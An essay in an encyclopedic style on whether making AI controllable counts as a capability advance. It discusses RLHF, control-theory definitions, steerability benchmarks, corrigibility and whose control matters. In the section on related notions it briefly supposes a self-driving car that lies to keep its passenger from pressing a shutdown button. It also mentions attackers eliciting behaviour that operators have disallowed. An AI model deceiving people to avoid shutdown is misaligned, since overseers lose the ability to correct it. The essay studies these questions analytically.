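# The argument that controllability is itself a capability

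## The argument and its background

The argument that controllability is itself a capability is part of the debate over how to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Its proponents claim that making an AI system reliably do what its users intend is itself an advance in capability, so any method that achieves this makes the system both more useful and more dangerous. This challenges a distinction that much of the field relies on, between capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and alignment research, which tries to make them pursue the goals people want. If the argument is right, much of alignment research is also capabilities research.

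An example from programming illustrates the dispute. In *IntentCoding*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-Coder, a language model that writes code, for a function that checks whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. The model's program runs but doesn't perform the requested check. It correctly rejects odd numbers, but then searches for the four terms among all whole numbers from 1 upwards, including odd ones, so it wrongly accepts 4 (as 1+1+1+1) and 6.

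A language model writes by scoring the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in the simplest setting, choosing the one with the highest score. At the point where the program needed a 2, the model gave 2 a score of 0.359 and 1 a score of 0.407. When the researchers hid the request from the model, the scores were 0.242 and 0.419, so the request had moved the scores in the right direction but not far enough. Their method measures how much the request changes each score and adds that change a second time, multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. At full strength, the scores in this example become 0.476 and 0.395, and the model chooses 2. (The complete method tries six strengths and combines the results.) On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, DeepSeek-Coder's success rate rose from 48.2% to 59.8%. Part of that gain comes from beam search,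 which tracks several candidate programs at once and reaches 51.8% without amplifying the request.

The remedy made the model more capable, if coding models are compared by their HumanEval scores. It did so without any training and without changing the model's knowledge of programming.

Training as a remedy raises the same question. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, by putting three solved problems before each new one. The solutions were sometimes correct and sometimes had subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling it to write correct code regardless helped only a little. They called this misalignment, which they defined in an appendix: a model is misaligned if it produces B where the user would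 prefer A, although it is capable of A and can tell which the user wants. "Capable" here covers anything that prompting can bring out, or fine-tuning (further training) on far less data than the original training used. By that definition, a small amount of fine-tuning that fixes the fault adds no capability, because the model already had it. In the same appendix, they nevertheless expected such fixes to "substantially boost models' usefulness".

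### The terms

The two answers rest on different notions. Competence is what a system would reliably succeed at if it were trying, whatever goal someone gave it. A system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its designers or users want. ("Trying" is a loose word for a language model, and Chen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far such a model has intentions.) Controllability is the degree to which a given party can get a system to do what that party intends, so any claim about it has to specify whose control is meant. User capability is what a person can do with the system. Fang and colleagues' remedy gave users more control over DeepSeek-Coder and raised user capability, but whether it raised competence is disputed.

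AI safety researchers usually distinguish what a system can do from its disposition, meaning what it tends to try to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. This definition takes the capabilities as given and concerns how the AI tends to use them.

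In practice, it is hard to tell a capability problem from an alignment problem. In *What is the alignment problem?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike calls it a capability problem when a system could not do the intended task, and an alignment problem when it could but does not do it as well as it could. He says he lumped the two together in the past because proving misalignment means proving that the system could have done what it did not do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a real conversation that illustrates the difficulty. A user asked for an algebraic calculation and got a Python script to run instead of a number. The transcript alone does not show whether the model could not do the calculation reliably, or could but drifted towards the kind of answer it usually gives.

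Researchers have classified similar failures as a problem of capability in one case and of control in another. Chen and colleagues found that each further step in a chain of simple instructions cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, and they listed this among the model's limitations. Fang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy fell from 93% with two simple constraints to 23% with four, and they treated this as a failure to follow the user's intent.

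### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method at the centre of the debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. A developer starts from a model that has learned to continue text. Such a model tends to continue whatever it finds in front of it, which is why buggy examples draw out buggy code. The developer has the model write several answers to each of many prompts and asks people which answer they prefer. A separate reward model then learns to give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, chosen so that the probability of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ comes out as

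$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second penalizes drift from $\pi_0$, the model before this step, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. By 2026 the judges were usually AI models that check a system's actions against a written specification or a model of preferences, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) describes in *An Alien Mind*.

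RLHF does not separate doing what the prompt requested from doing it well. A rater may prefer one program because it accounts for the word "even" in the prompt and another because it runs without errors, and the reward model turns both preferences into the same kind of score. A single update can therefore raise both users' control and the model's competence, and a higher score does not show how much each improved.

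### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A control method raises the rate at which a system fulfils its users' intentions.
2. What users can get done with a system is that system's capability.
3. So a control method is a capability advance.
4. Capability advances make systems more useful.
5. Capability advances also make systems more dangerous.
6. So a control method makes systems both more useful and more dangerous.

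The word "users" in Premise 1 limits the argument, as it stands, to methods that give more control to the people who use the system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that training a system to follow its developer's wishes can leave users with less control, for instance when the system refuses an instruction.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which equates capability with user capability. Someone who takes capability to mean competence will reject this premise and say that DeepSeek-Coder's users got more out of an equally competent model. A defender can reply that people pay for, and suffer from, what a model does, and that competence nobody can use makes no difference to anyone. That reply has some force, but a defender who makes it concedes that such competence can exist, and so that competence and user capability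 differ.

The meaning of "capability" may also shift between premises. Premise 5 sounds most natural if capability means competence, since a system able to break into computers is more dangerous than one that is not, almost regardless of who directs it. But premise 2 is about user capability, and if the meaning differs between the two premises, step 6 does not follow. To keep the meaning fixed, a defender has to show that increasing what users can get done is itself dangerous. Misuse risk, the risk of harm from people who direct a system that obeys them, is a plausible basis for that claim. Takeover risk, the risk of harm from a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, is a much weaker basis, because better control should reduce it.

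Critics often conclude from the six steps that work on control is not alignment progress. Even if all six steps hold, that conclusion needs another premise, usually unstated, that no single result can be both a capability advance and alignment progress. The steps do not support this exclusivity premise, and one way of defending them undermines it. If "capability" and "alignment" both mean fulfilling more of users' intentions, then every control method advances both, and the exclusivity premise is false in every case. A critic can rescue the premise by defining alignment as something else, such as a system's disposition, but must then show that control methods leave dispositions unchanged, which none of the six steps addresses. Chen and colleagues accepted that a result could be of both kinds. They suggested RLHF for Codex because it had improved the alignment of language models and, as a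 consequence, their performance on other tasks.

A weaker premise, that results advancing both alignment and capabilities usually do more harm than good, avoids the logical problem. *A note about differential technological development* argues this against researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Its toy model treats serial time as a critical resource. Serial time is the calendar years in which findings can build on one another before AI matches people in all areas. A result that brings that day two years closer uses up two of those years, so its contribution to alignment has to outweigh the loss. On this view, the result may well count as alignment progress, but the objection is that it uses up too much time for what it contributes.

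### Three versions of the claim

People who say controllability is a capability may be making any of three claims, and evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to the others.

Some people who make this argument are claiming that anything that gets a system to do more of what its users want is a capability advance by definition. No experiment could refute this version of the argument. It depends instead on how researchers use the word "capability" and whether the proposed usage makes a distinction worth making. A definition broad enough to cover anything that makes AI more useful will include most alignment research, along with faster chips and better programming libraries, and it won't help anyone decide which of them to worry about.

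The measured-effect version of the argument claims that methods which raise control also raise test performance. The right evidence is a comparison of the same model with and without the method, on tasks whose scoring does not depend on the model's willingness to follow instructions. Few tests meet that condition. HumanEval does not, because a model that can write loops but ignores the word "even" in a problem fails it just as a model that cannot write loops does. DeepSeek-Coder's extra points are therefore good evidence that control raises measured performance, but poor evidence that it raises competence.

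According to the version by consequence, control methods change the world outside the laboratory by making AI products worth buying, attracting investment and giving people with bad aims a more obedient tool. The evidence is historical and economic, and nearly always involves a guess about what would have happened without these methods. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes this argument by linking early RLHF research to InstructGPT, and then to ChatGPT and the billions of dollars that followed. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. The essay also reports that Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. The essay finds his case unconvincing, but no benchmark could settle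 the disagreement.

One version of the argument can be true where another is false. RLHF might have changed the industry without changing the models' competence, because it let ordinary people use what the models could already do. Conversely, a decoding method like Fang and colleagues' can raise scores by a fifth without visibly affecting investment.

### Who has made the argument

A common form of the argument on AI safety forums uses the example of a chess program. Its makers intend it to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intend, and alignment and capability seem to rise together. This is the version by definition, and it depends on defining alignment as getting a system to do what its makers intend. If alignment instead means intent alignment, the property of *trying* to do what they intend, then a weak program that puts all its computation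 into looking for the winning move is as aligned as a world-class one, but less competent.

The late-2025 essay "Alignment is capability", on the site Off-Policy, states the claim in its title. Taken literally, the title goes further than the six steps, because it equates the two, so a gain in capability would also be a gain in alignment. The chess example has the same implication. More computing power makes language models better at giving users what they ask for, so on this reading a new data centre would be alignment progress. Some holders of the view may accept that, but the word "alignment" would then add very little to what "capability" already means.

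Other writers argue from consequences. The scientist Michael Nielsen has argued that alignment work speeds up the development of dangerous AI, and the essay "The Alignment Trap" argues that more controllable systems bring dangers of their own. *What just happened?* concludes that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, because alignment researchers played such a large part in advancing the frontier. It does not claim to know that this acceleration was bad for the world, so it asserts the "more useful" half of the argument more confidently than the "more dangerous" half.

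The leaders of OpenAI have said for years that progress on safety and progress on capabilities are hard to separate. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that treating the two separately was a "false dichotomy" because they are correlated in many ways. He also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise, which makes sense only if the two are distinct. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that progress on alignment and monitoring had been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and he gave an example of each helping the other. RLHF, an alignment technique, was key to training the early AI assistants, and advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

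Pachocki also distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict. He says that work on goal alignment has been extremely relevant in practice, but that he mostly means value alignment when he speaks of alignment's long-term importance. The six steps fit goal alignment well but value alignment badly, since a system that acts on its principles may at times do less of what a user asks. Pachocki also worries that alignment may not outpace general intelligence by enough. Altman expressed a similar concern that month in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), saying he suspected that OpenAI would from now on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Both concerns assume that progress on alignment is distinct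 from progress on capability. The two men claim that each helps the other, which is compatible with either one falling behind.

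## What controllability means and how it is measured

Engineers had a precise definition of controllability long before anyone applied the word to AI. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, describes a system by its possible states and the external inputs it can receive. The system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other in finite time.

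This definition relies on the reachable set $\mathcal{R}(x_0)$, which contains every state that some sequence of inputs can produce from a starting state $x_0$. A system is controllable when $\mathcal{R}(x_0)$ includes every possible state for every $x_0$. For example, a safe with a keypad is either locked or open. Typing the code opens it and closing the door locks it, so the reachable set from either state is {locked, open} and the safe is controllable. A fuse also has two states, intact and blown, but it is not controllable because the reachable set from "blown" is just {blown}.

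The definition only requires that a suitable input exists, so a safe whose owner has forgotten the code still counts as controllable. This matters for the argument that controllability is a capability because the argument's first premise is about how often users get what they intend, and the safe's owner can't open it.

### Language models as control systems

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, carried the definition over to language models. The state is all the text so far, an input is a token that someone adds to it, and the output is the last few tokens. A model is output controllable if, from every starting text, every possible output has some prompt that leads to it. (They exclude the trivial case in which the prompter simply types the desired output.) Nobody could check this for all texts, so they also defined a version that an experiment can estimate.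 Given a collection of starting texts $x_0$, each paired with a wanted output $y$, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if

$$\Pr\{y \notin \mathcal{R}^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{R}^k(x_0)$ contains the outputs reachable with a prompt of at most $k$ tokens. With $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, for example, prompts of up to ten tokens can produce at least 97% of the wanted outputs.

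"What's the Magic Word?" tested three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts, each 8 to 32 tokens long. For each excerpt, a computer search looked for up to ten tokens that, when placed before the excerpt, would make the model choose the token that came next in the article. The search succeeded over 97% of the time. When the targets were the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b was 46%. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens became the model's top choice when four or fewer tokens were added.

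A failed search does not prove that no prompt exists, so these figures are lower bounds. To find limits from the other side, Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem about self-attention, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. No prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the wanted output if, at any position $i$,

$$\|\mathbf{Y}_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}\| > k\,\gamma_i.$$

The left side measures how far the fixed text, on its own, pushes the output away from the wanted direction. The factor $\gamma_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and a cap on the size of the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Since the right side grows in proportion to $k$, there are fewer outputs that the theorem proves unreachable when the prompt is longer. However, the theorem covers only a single layer of models that have dozens.

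A short prompt can strongly influence the next token. This is weak evidence that users can control the model, because the prompts did not have to make sense and a person probably would not have found them by hand. An earlier paper, *Taming AI Bots* (2023), restricts the definition to meaningful sentences and sets a time limit. A well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with some probability, so the question of controllability is nearly trivial without a tight limit. If the person has only a working day to find the prompt, the reachable set shrinks, and they may not be able to steer the model to a particular meaning.

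*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from researchers at Apple and two universities, measures controllability in a setting closer to ordinary use. The inputs are requests and follow-up remarks of the kind a user might write, and the output is a measured property of the answer, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper defines the $\alpha$-controllable set as the values reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of conversation openings, rather than from every opening. In its example, a conversation opens with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing at all, and the user then requests a sentence of some length from 1 to 10. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, and no other length is, those four lengths form the $\alpha$-controllable set for $\alpha = 0.25$.

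The toolkit estimates these sets by sampling, without looking inside the model. To map what is reachable from one opening, it divides the possible results into $N$ bins and draws at least

$$m = \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

random inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample then includes every bin that a random input would hit with probability $p$ or more. For ten bins, with $\delta$ and $p$ both at 0.05, that takes 104 inputs. Repeating the procedure from many openings, and keeping only the values reached from all of them, gives the estimate of the controllable set.

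Cheng and colleagues score coverage as the share of possible values that the model produces. Coverage does not measure whether users got the value they requested. A model that wrote ten words when asked for one, nine when asked for two, and so on would have full coverage. They therefore measure calibration separately, by comparing each request with its result.

In the formality test, none of three small open models was fully controllable within five turns when the user began with a bare request. When the request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Telling a model that its last story was too formal or too informal often made it overshoot in the other direction. Larger Qwen models had better coverage, but after a bare request even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average,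 compared with 0.33 for values picked at random. When image models were asked for a specific number of objects, from 0 to 20, on a white background, the best model was typically off by about 3.5.

Results varied so much between tasks that a single controllability score for a model would mean little. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an even or odd number or a string of a given length, but poorly calibrated for formality. The statistical guarantees hold only for the requests, openings and measuring instrument the experimenter chose.

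### Steerability

The forgetful owner of the safe lacks what researchers call steerability, the ability to get a wanted result by asking for it in an ordinary way. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separated this from what a model can produce at all. Let $X$ be all possible outputs, $S_m$ the outputs that model $m$ can produce, and $r$ a function that gives the value of each output to a particular user. Write $r^*_A$ for the highest value available in a set $A$, and $h(m,r)$ for the output that the user actually ends up with. Then

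$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

The producibility gap is what the user loses because the model cannot produce the ideal output. The steerability gap is what the user loses because they cannot get the best output the model can produce. User capability depends on both. Of the formal measures discussed here, this one comes closest to separating controllability from competence. However, producibility is not the same as competence, because a model can produce a right answer by luck, while competence means succeeding reliably.

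To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues needed goals that a model could certainly meet, so they used pictures generated by the ten image models they were testing. They showed each picture to a person, who had five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the model that had made it. Other people judged the attempts for 554 goal pictures and rated them unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rewriting the first prompt without knowledge of the goal achieved more than half of the improvement that people did.

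Poor prompting does not fully explain this gap. In 54% of cases, the judges thought the user's first prompt described the goal picture better than it described the picture the model made from it. Vafa and colleagues more than doubled the improvement by letting users choose among suggested images instead of rewriting their prompts, so the interface accounts for part of the gap.

With text, a model can miss the request in more than one way, and Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure these errors separately in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite passages and scored each passage from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each passage is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request is a move from the source $\mathbf{z}_0$ to a goal $\mathbf{z}^*$. If the rewrite lands at $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$, the steering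 error is the distance $\|\hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}^*\|$. They split this error into miscalibration (moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction) and side effects (changes nobody requested).

Suppose someone wants to raise a passage's reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and keep its formality at 0.5. The model returns a passage with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$. Miscalibration is the shortfall of 0.1 divided by the requested change of 0.4, which is 0.25. The side-effect score is the unrequested change of 0.3 divided by the total movement of about 0.42, which is about 0.71.

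Real models did about as badly on side effects as this invented one. In the main test of 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3-70B had the best median side-effect score, 0.718. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error from a single answer, 0.429, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that chose random levels. Larger Llama models were better calibrated than smaller ones but had almost as many side effects. Llama 3.3-70B tended to make text more formal when asked for harder text, and its median error was 0.535 on requests that went against this association and 0.404 on requests that went with it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers don't describe current systems.

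Taking the best of four answers from the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B gave a median error of 0.404, lower than any model's single answer. The small model could therefore write better rewrites, but it seldom did so in response to an ordinary request. This looks more like a lack of control than a lack of competence, although the best answer was picked using the scoring formula itself, which a user would not have.

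Chang and colleagues then trained the same small model by reinforcement learning to reduce its steering error, in a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Nearly all of the gain came from better calibration, and the side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. But the untrained model's side-effect score was misleadingly low because it returned 13% of the passages unchanged, which counts as having no side effects.

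Precise requests generally seem harder for models to follow. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark covering areas such as personality and features of language, reports that steering gets worse as the goal becomes more specific. The benchmark relies on AI judges, which can be biased, but its result fits Fang and colleagues' finding that accuracy drops sharply as constraints are added.

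### Related notions

Controllability is easy to confuse with several other properties of AI systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" A car that takes the command literally stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. A more perceptive car infers that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls over at the next rest stop. A paternalistic car doesn't wait for a command, and stops at a gym because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

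Instruction following means doing what the words of a request specify. The literal-minded car does this perfectly, but a passenger who wanted a restroom still does not get what they intended. A more carefully phrased request would work, so a literal system gives more control to people who know how to phrase requests for it. The driver of an ordinary car has a great deal of control through the steering wheel and pedals, even though the car follows no instructions.

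Intent alignment is about what a system is trying to do. If the perceptive car heads for the rest stop but misses the exit because it misreads a sign, it has tried to do what the passenger wanted and failed. The ordinary car isn't trying to do anything, but it still goes where the driver intends. A system with a good disposition can therefore be hard to control, and a method can increase control without changing a system's disposition.

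A corrigible system accepts being corrected, retrained or shut down by those entitled to do so. *Human Control* (2023) formalizes a version of corrigibility for shutdown, in which the system must follow the human's instructions and must not inappropriately influence the decision to disengage. If the paternalistic car ignored every destination the passenger named, but always stopped when they pressed a red button and never tried to talk them out of pressing it, the passenger could shut it down but could hardly use it to get anywhere. A car that drove wherever the passenger asked, but lied to keep them from pressing the button, would not be corrigible, even though the passenger would have plenty of control over the route.

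Some researchers use "controllability" to mean something close to corrigibility. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define it as a system's ability to remain reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable and constrainable by explicit signals while it runs. Without such signals, the system should be as useful as before. Improving this kind of controllability need not let users do anything new, so it is a much less plausible example of a capability advance than improving steerability.

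Controllability also differs from predictability. A car with jammed steering is predictable but can't be steered, while a taxi passenger may reach the right address by a route they could not have predicted. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable, since every user gets the best output the model can make. In control theory, the same model would be uncontrollable if users wanted any other output, because its reachable set contains only that one. A high steerability score is therefore of little use unless the model can also produce a good range of outputs.

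### Whose control

Control is a relation between two parties. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines system A as controlling system B if A can influence B to bring about the states A wants. The definition has to include A. If a bank changes the code to the safe and tells only the manager, control passes from the customer to the manager, even though the safe has the same two states and the same reachable sets as before.

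The parties also differ in the inputs they can give an AI model. Cheng and colleagues write the reachable set as $\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t)$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of allowed inputs and $t$ is the number of turns. A chatbot's user can usually only send messages, while its developer can also write standing instructions that apply to every conversation, or train the model further. The same model's reachable set is therefore larger for the developer than for the user.

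Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot to refuse requests for individual drug doses. Before the training, users could get this information by asking, whether or not the developer wanted them to. Afterwards, users have less control over the chatbot and the developer has more. Calling the chatbot "more controllable" without saying who controls it would hide this change, as would averaging the two parties' levels of control.

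*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) makes a related distinction between authorized steerability, the ability of legitimate operators to reliably enforce the behaviour they intend, and unauthorized steerability, the ability of attackers to elicit behaviour the operators have disallowed. Successful refusal training should increase the first and reduce the second. But both can increase together, especially in open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and use the same mechanisms that give builders reliable control.

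Whether a given controller is in control can depend on the goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats being in control as a function $f(g,s)$ of a goal $g$ and a system $s$. Its value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it, even if something goes wrong in the end. A user of the medical chatbot may be in control when the goal is to understand a diagnosis but not when it is to obtain a dose.

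Any benchmark of control must therefore choose whose goals to count and how much weight to give them. Chang and colleagues weight all goals equally, so "more formal but shorter" counts as much as "more formal and longer", even though people request the second far more often. The same models would probably score higher if goals were weighted by how often people request them, since the models did better on requests that fit the usual associations between features of text. But that score would overstate how much control people with unusual aims have. A score for the developer's control would need a different set of goals, including that some users' requests should fail.

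## Whether controllability fits the definition of a capability

The claim that controllability is a capability by definition requires a definition of capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried".

This conditional definition belongs to an old family of views about what people can do. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, traces the family to David Hume and compares it with a rival view, on which people are able to do whatever their nature and circumstances leave possible. The rival view counts too many things as abilities. An uncoordinated five-year-old throwing darts could hit the bullseye, but few people would say that she is able to. Requiring success to be likely would exclude some real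 abilities. A professor in the middle of a talk is able to take off her shoes and leave the room, although she almost certainly won't. She is able to because she would succeed if she tried. A conditional definition therefore separates what people are able to do from what they are inclined to do, and the definitional version of the argument depends on treating these as the same.

### How a model can "try"

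Harding and Sharadin want a definition of a capability that works whether or not language models have intentions. They start with cases in which success isn't evidence of ability. A man who has memorized the labels might sort genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, even though he can't detect forgeries. Similarly, a model told to output 57 whatever the question can answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Real tests have the same problem. BERT, an older language model, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as looking for shared words. It did worse when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts fail.

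To test for an ability, someone has to choose a set of queries, such as pairs of numbers to add, and a rule for what counts as success. They also have to fix the background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the procedure that picks tokens from the model's scores. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do $X$ if and only if there is some set of background conditions $B$ in which a conditional reliably holds across the queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at $X$, then the output succeeds at $X$. In terms of probability, this means roughly that

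$$\Pr(\text{success at } X \mid \text{output directed at } X,\ B)$$

is high for at least one choice of $B$.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for being "directed at $X$", which takes the place of trying. An output is directed at $X$ if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to $X$, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the tester can replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and then ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", which should not. The model that outputs 57 on instruction fails the first check. A model can pass both checks and still be bad at addition, because the test doesn't require correct answers. The tester then discards every output that was not directed at $X$ and checks how often the rest succeed. If few outputs remain, the result is weak evidence. Harding and Sharadin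 also concede that behaviour alone may not show what a model was directed at, so researchers may have to look inside the model.

This test applies clearly to DeepSeek-Coder's faulty check for a sum of four even numbers. The model preferred 1 to 2 with or without the request in view, which suggests it was not directed at the requested check at that point. If so, the faulty program is not evidence that the model lacks the competence to write a correct one.

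Fang and colleagues' remedy changed how the program picks tokens from the model's scores. Harding and Sharadin count this procedure as a background condition and identify the model with the function that produces the scores. Since a model needs to succeed only under *some* background conditions to have a capability, a better procedure can reveal a capability but cannot create one. On this definition, DeepSeek-Coder's capability did not increase when its HumanEval score rose.

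That verdict depends on what counts as part of the model, which Harding and Sharadin admit is largely a matter of convention. They suggest including anything that stays fixed across all evaluations. If a company sold DeepSeek-Coder with the new procedure built in, and everyone tested it that way, the company could reasonably call the package more capable than the old one. Defenders of the definitional version can therefore often reach the conclusion they want by talking about the whole product instead of the model inside it.

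Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to sort other methods. Putting solved examples in a prompt helps a model try the right task, while asking it to write out its reasoning raises its chance of success when it does try. They think RLHF mostly changes what a model tries to do and leaves most of its abilities unchanged. That is a claim about the effects of training, so the definition alone can't establish it.

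### The model's ability and the user's

Claims that a model can do something differ from claims that a person can do it with the model. Harding and Sharadin draw this distinction in a footnote and leave the analysis of user ability to another paper. In their example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model can't create it by itself. Conversely, if a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer before it reached the user, the model would keep its general ability to write such answers, but nobody could obtain one through the product.

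The conditional definition extends to users. A person can do $X$ with a model if they would reliably succeed when they tried to use the model to do $X$. Their success depends partly on the model's disposition to do as they ask, so a method that improves this disposition will usually increase what they can do.

Controllability does not fit the definition, however, when the ability belongs to the model. Let $X$ be "what the user intends". A model can do $X$ if it would reliably do so when it tried. This ability isn't controllability, because a model could have it and never use it for anyone. For the user to have control, the model must also try when the user asks. The definition covers only what would happen if the model tried, so the tendency to try is a disposition and not part of the ability.

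The definitional version of the argument confuses users' abilities with the system's. Its premise is that more control lets users get more done, but its conclusion is that the system itself has become more capable. People can use "capability" to mean what users can do, as product reviewers often do, but they then need separate grounds for any claim about the system's own competence, such as how well it would do at a goal its users opposed.

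Philosophers also debate whether ability requires control, but they mean agents' control over their own actions, so the debate doesn't help the defender whichever side is right. A darts player can have excellent control over her darts while the crowd, whose requests she ignores, has no control over her. Several philosophers have held that a fluke does not show ability. Anthony Kenny gave the example of a man who never knows whether "seize" is an exception to the spelling rule and guesses right half the time. Each correct guess is a success, but he can't spell the word. Mandelkern argues that ability doesn't require control, using people's judgements about how probable it is that someone is able to do something.

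### Understanding what the user wants

The defender's best reply is that working out what someone wants is itself a competence. The perceptive car that takes "Please stop the car!" to mean the next rest stop has done something difficult, which a less competent car could not do even if it tried. This reply is correct as far as it goes. Chen and colleagues' definition of misalignment already allows for it by requiring that the model can tell which output the user wants. Interpreting requests also fits Harding and Sharadin's definition as well as addition does, because a model can be directed at finding out what a user means and still get it wrong.

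So controllability has a competence inside it. To see how much of it is competence, one can split a user's chance of getting what they want into three factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{u}_{\text{understanding}} \times \underbrace{d}_{\text{disposition}} \times \underbrace{e}_{\text{execution}}$$

Here $u$ is the chance that the model works out what the user wants, $d$ is the chance that it then tries to do it, and $e$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a coding model, A, has $u$ = 0.9, $d$ = 0.5 and $e$ = 0.8. Its users succeed 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36). If a control method raises $d$ to 1 and changes nothing else, the rate doubles to 72%.

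The score alone cannot show that the improvement came from disposition. Model B starts with a disposition of 0.8 and an execution of 0.5, so it also scores 0.36. Extra training in programming raises its execution to 1, and its score also rises to 0.72.

Giving both models a different goal reveals the difference between them. Suppose a security team wants to train code reviewers on functions that pass ordinary tests but contain a hidden fault. Assume that writing these functions takes the same programming skill, that both models understand the goal 90% of the time, and that both try to pursue it half the time, since neither improvement was aimed at this goal.

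| | Understanding | Disposition (old goal) | Execution | Success (old goal) | Success (new goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Model A after | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Model B before | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.225 |
| Model B after | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Unlike Model A's gain, Model B's gain carries over to the new goal, and would carry over to any goal that needs the same skill. By this test, understanding is in the same category as execution, because a system that reads people well can use that skill to help or deceive them.

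The tester has to give the model the new goal in a way that the control method has not improved. Training often makes a model more willing to do whatever its user asks, not just one kind of task. If the tester states the new goal as an ordinary request, model A may do better at that too, and the gain will look like better execution. The tester can avoid this by lightly training the earlier and later versions of each model on the new goal until both always try. Model A would then score 0.72 in both versions, while model B would go from 0.45 to 0.9.

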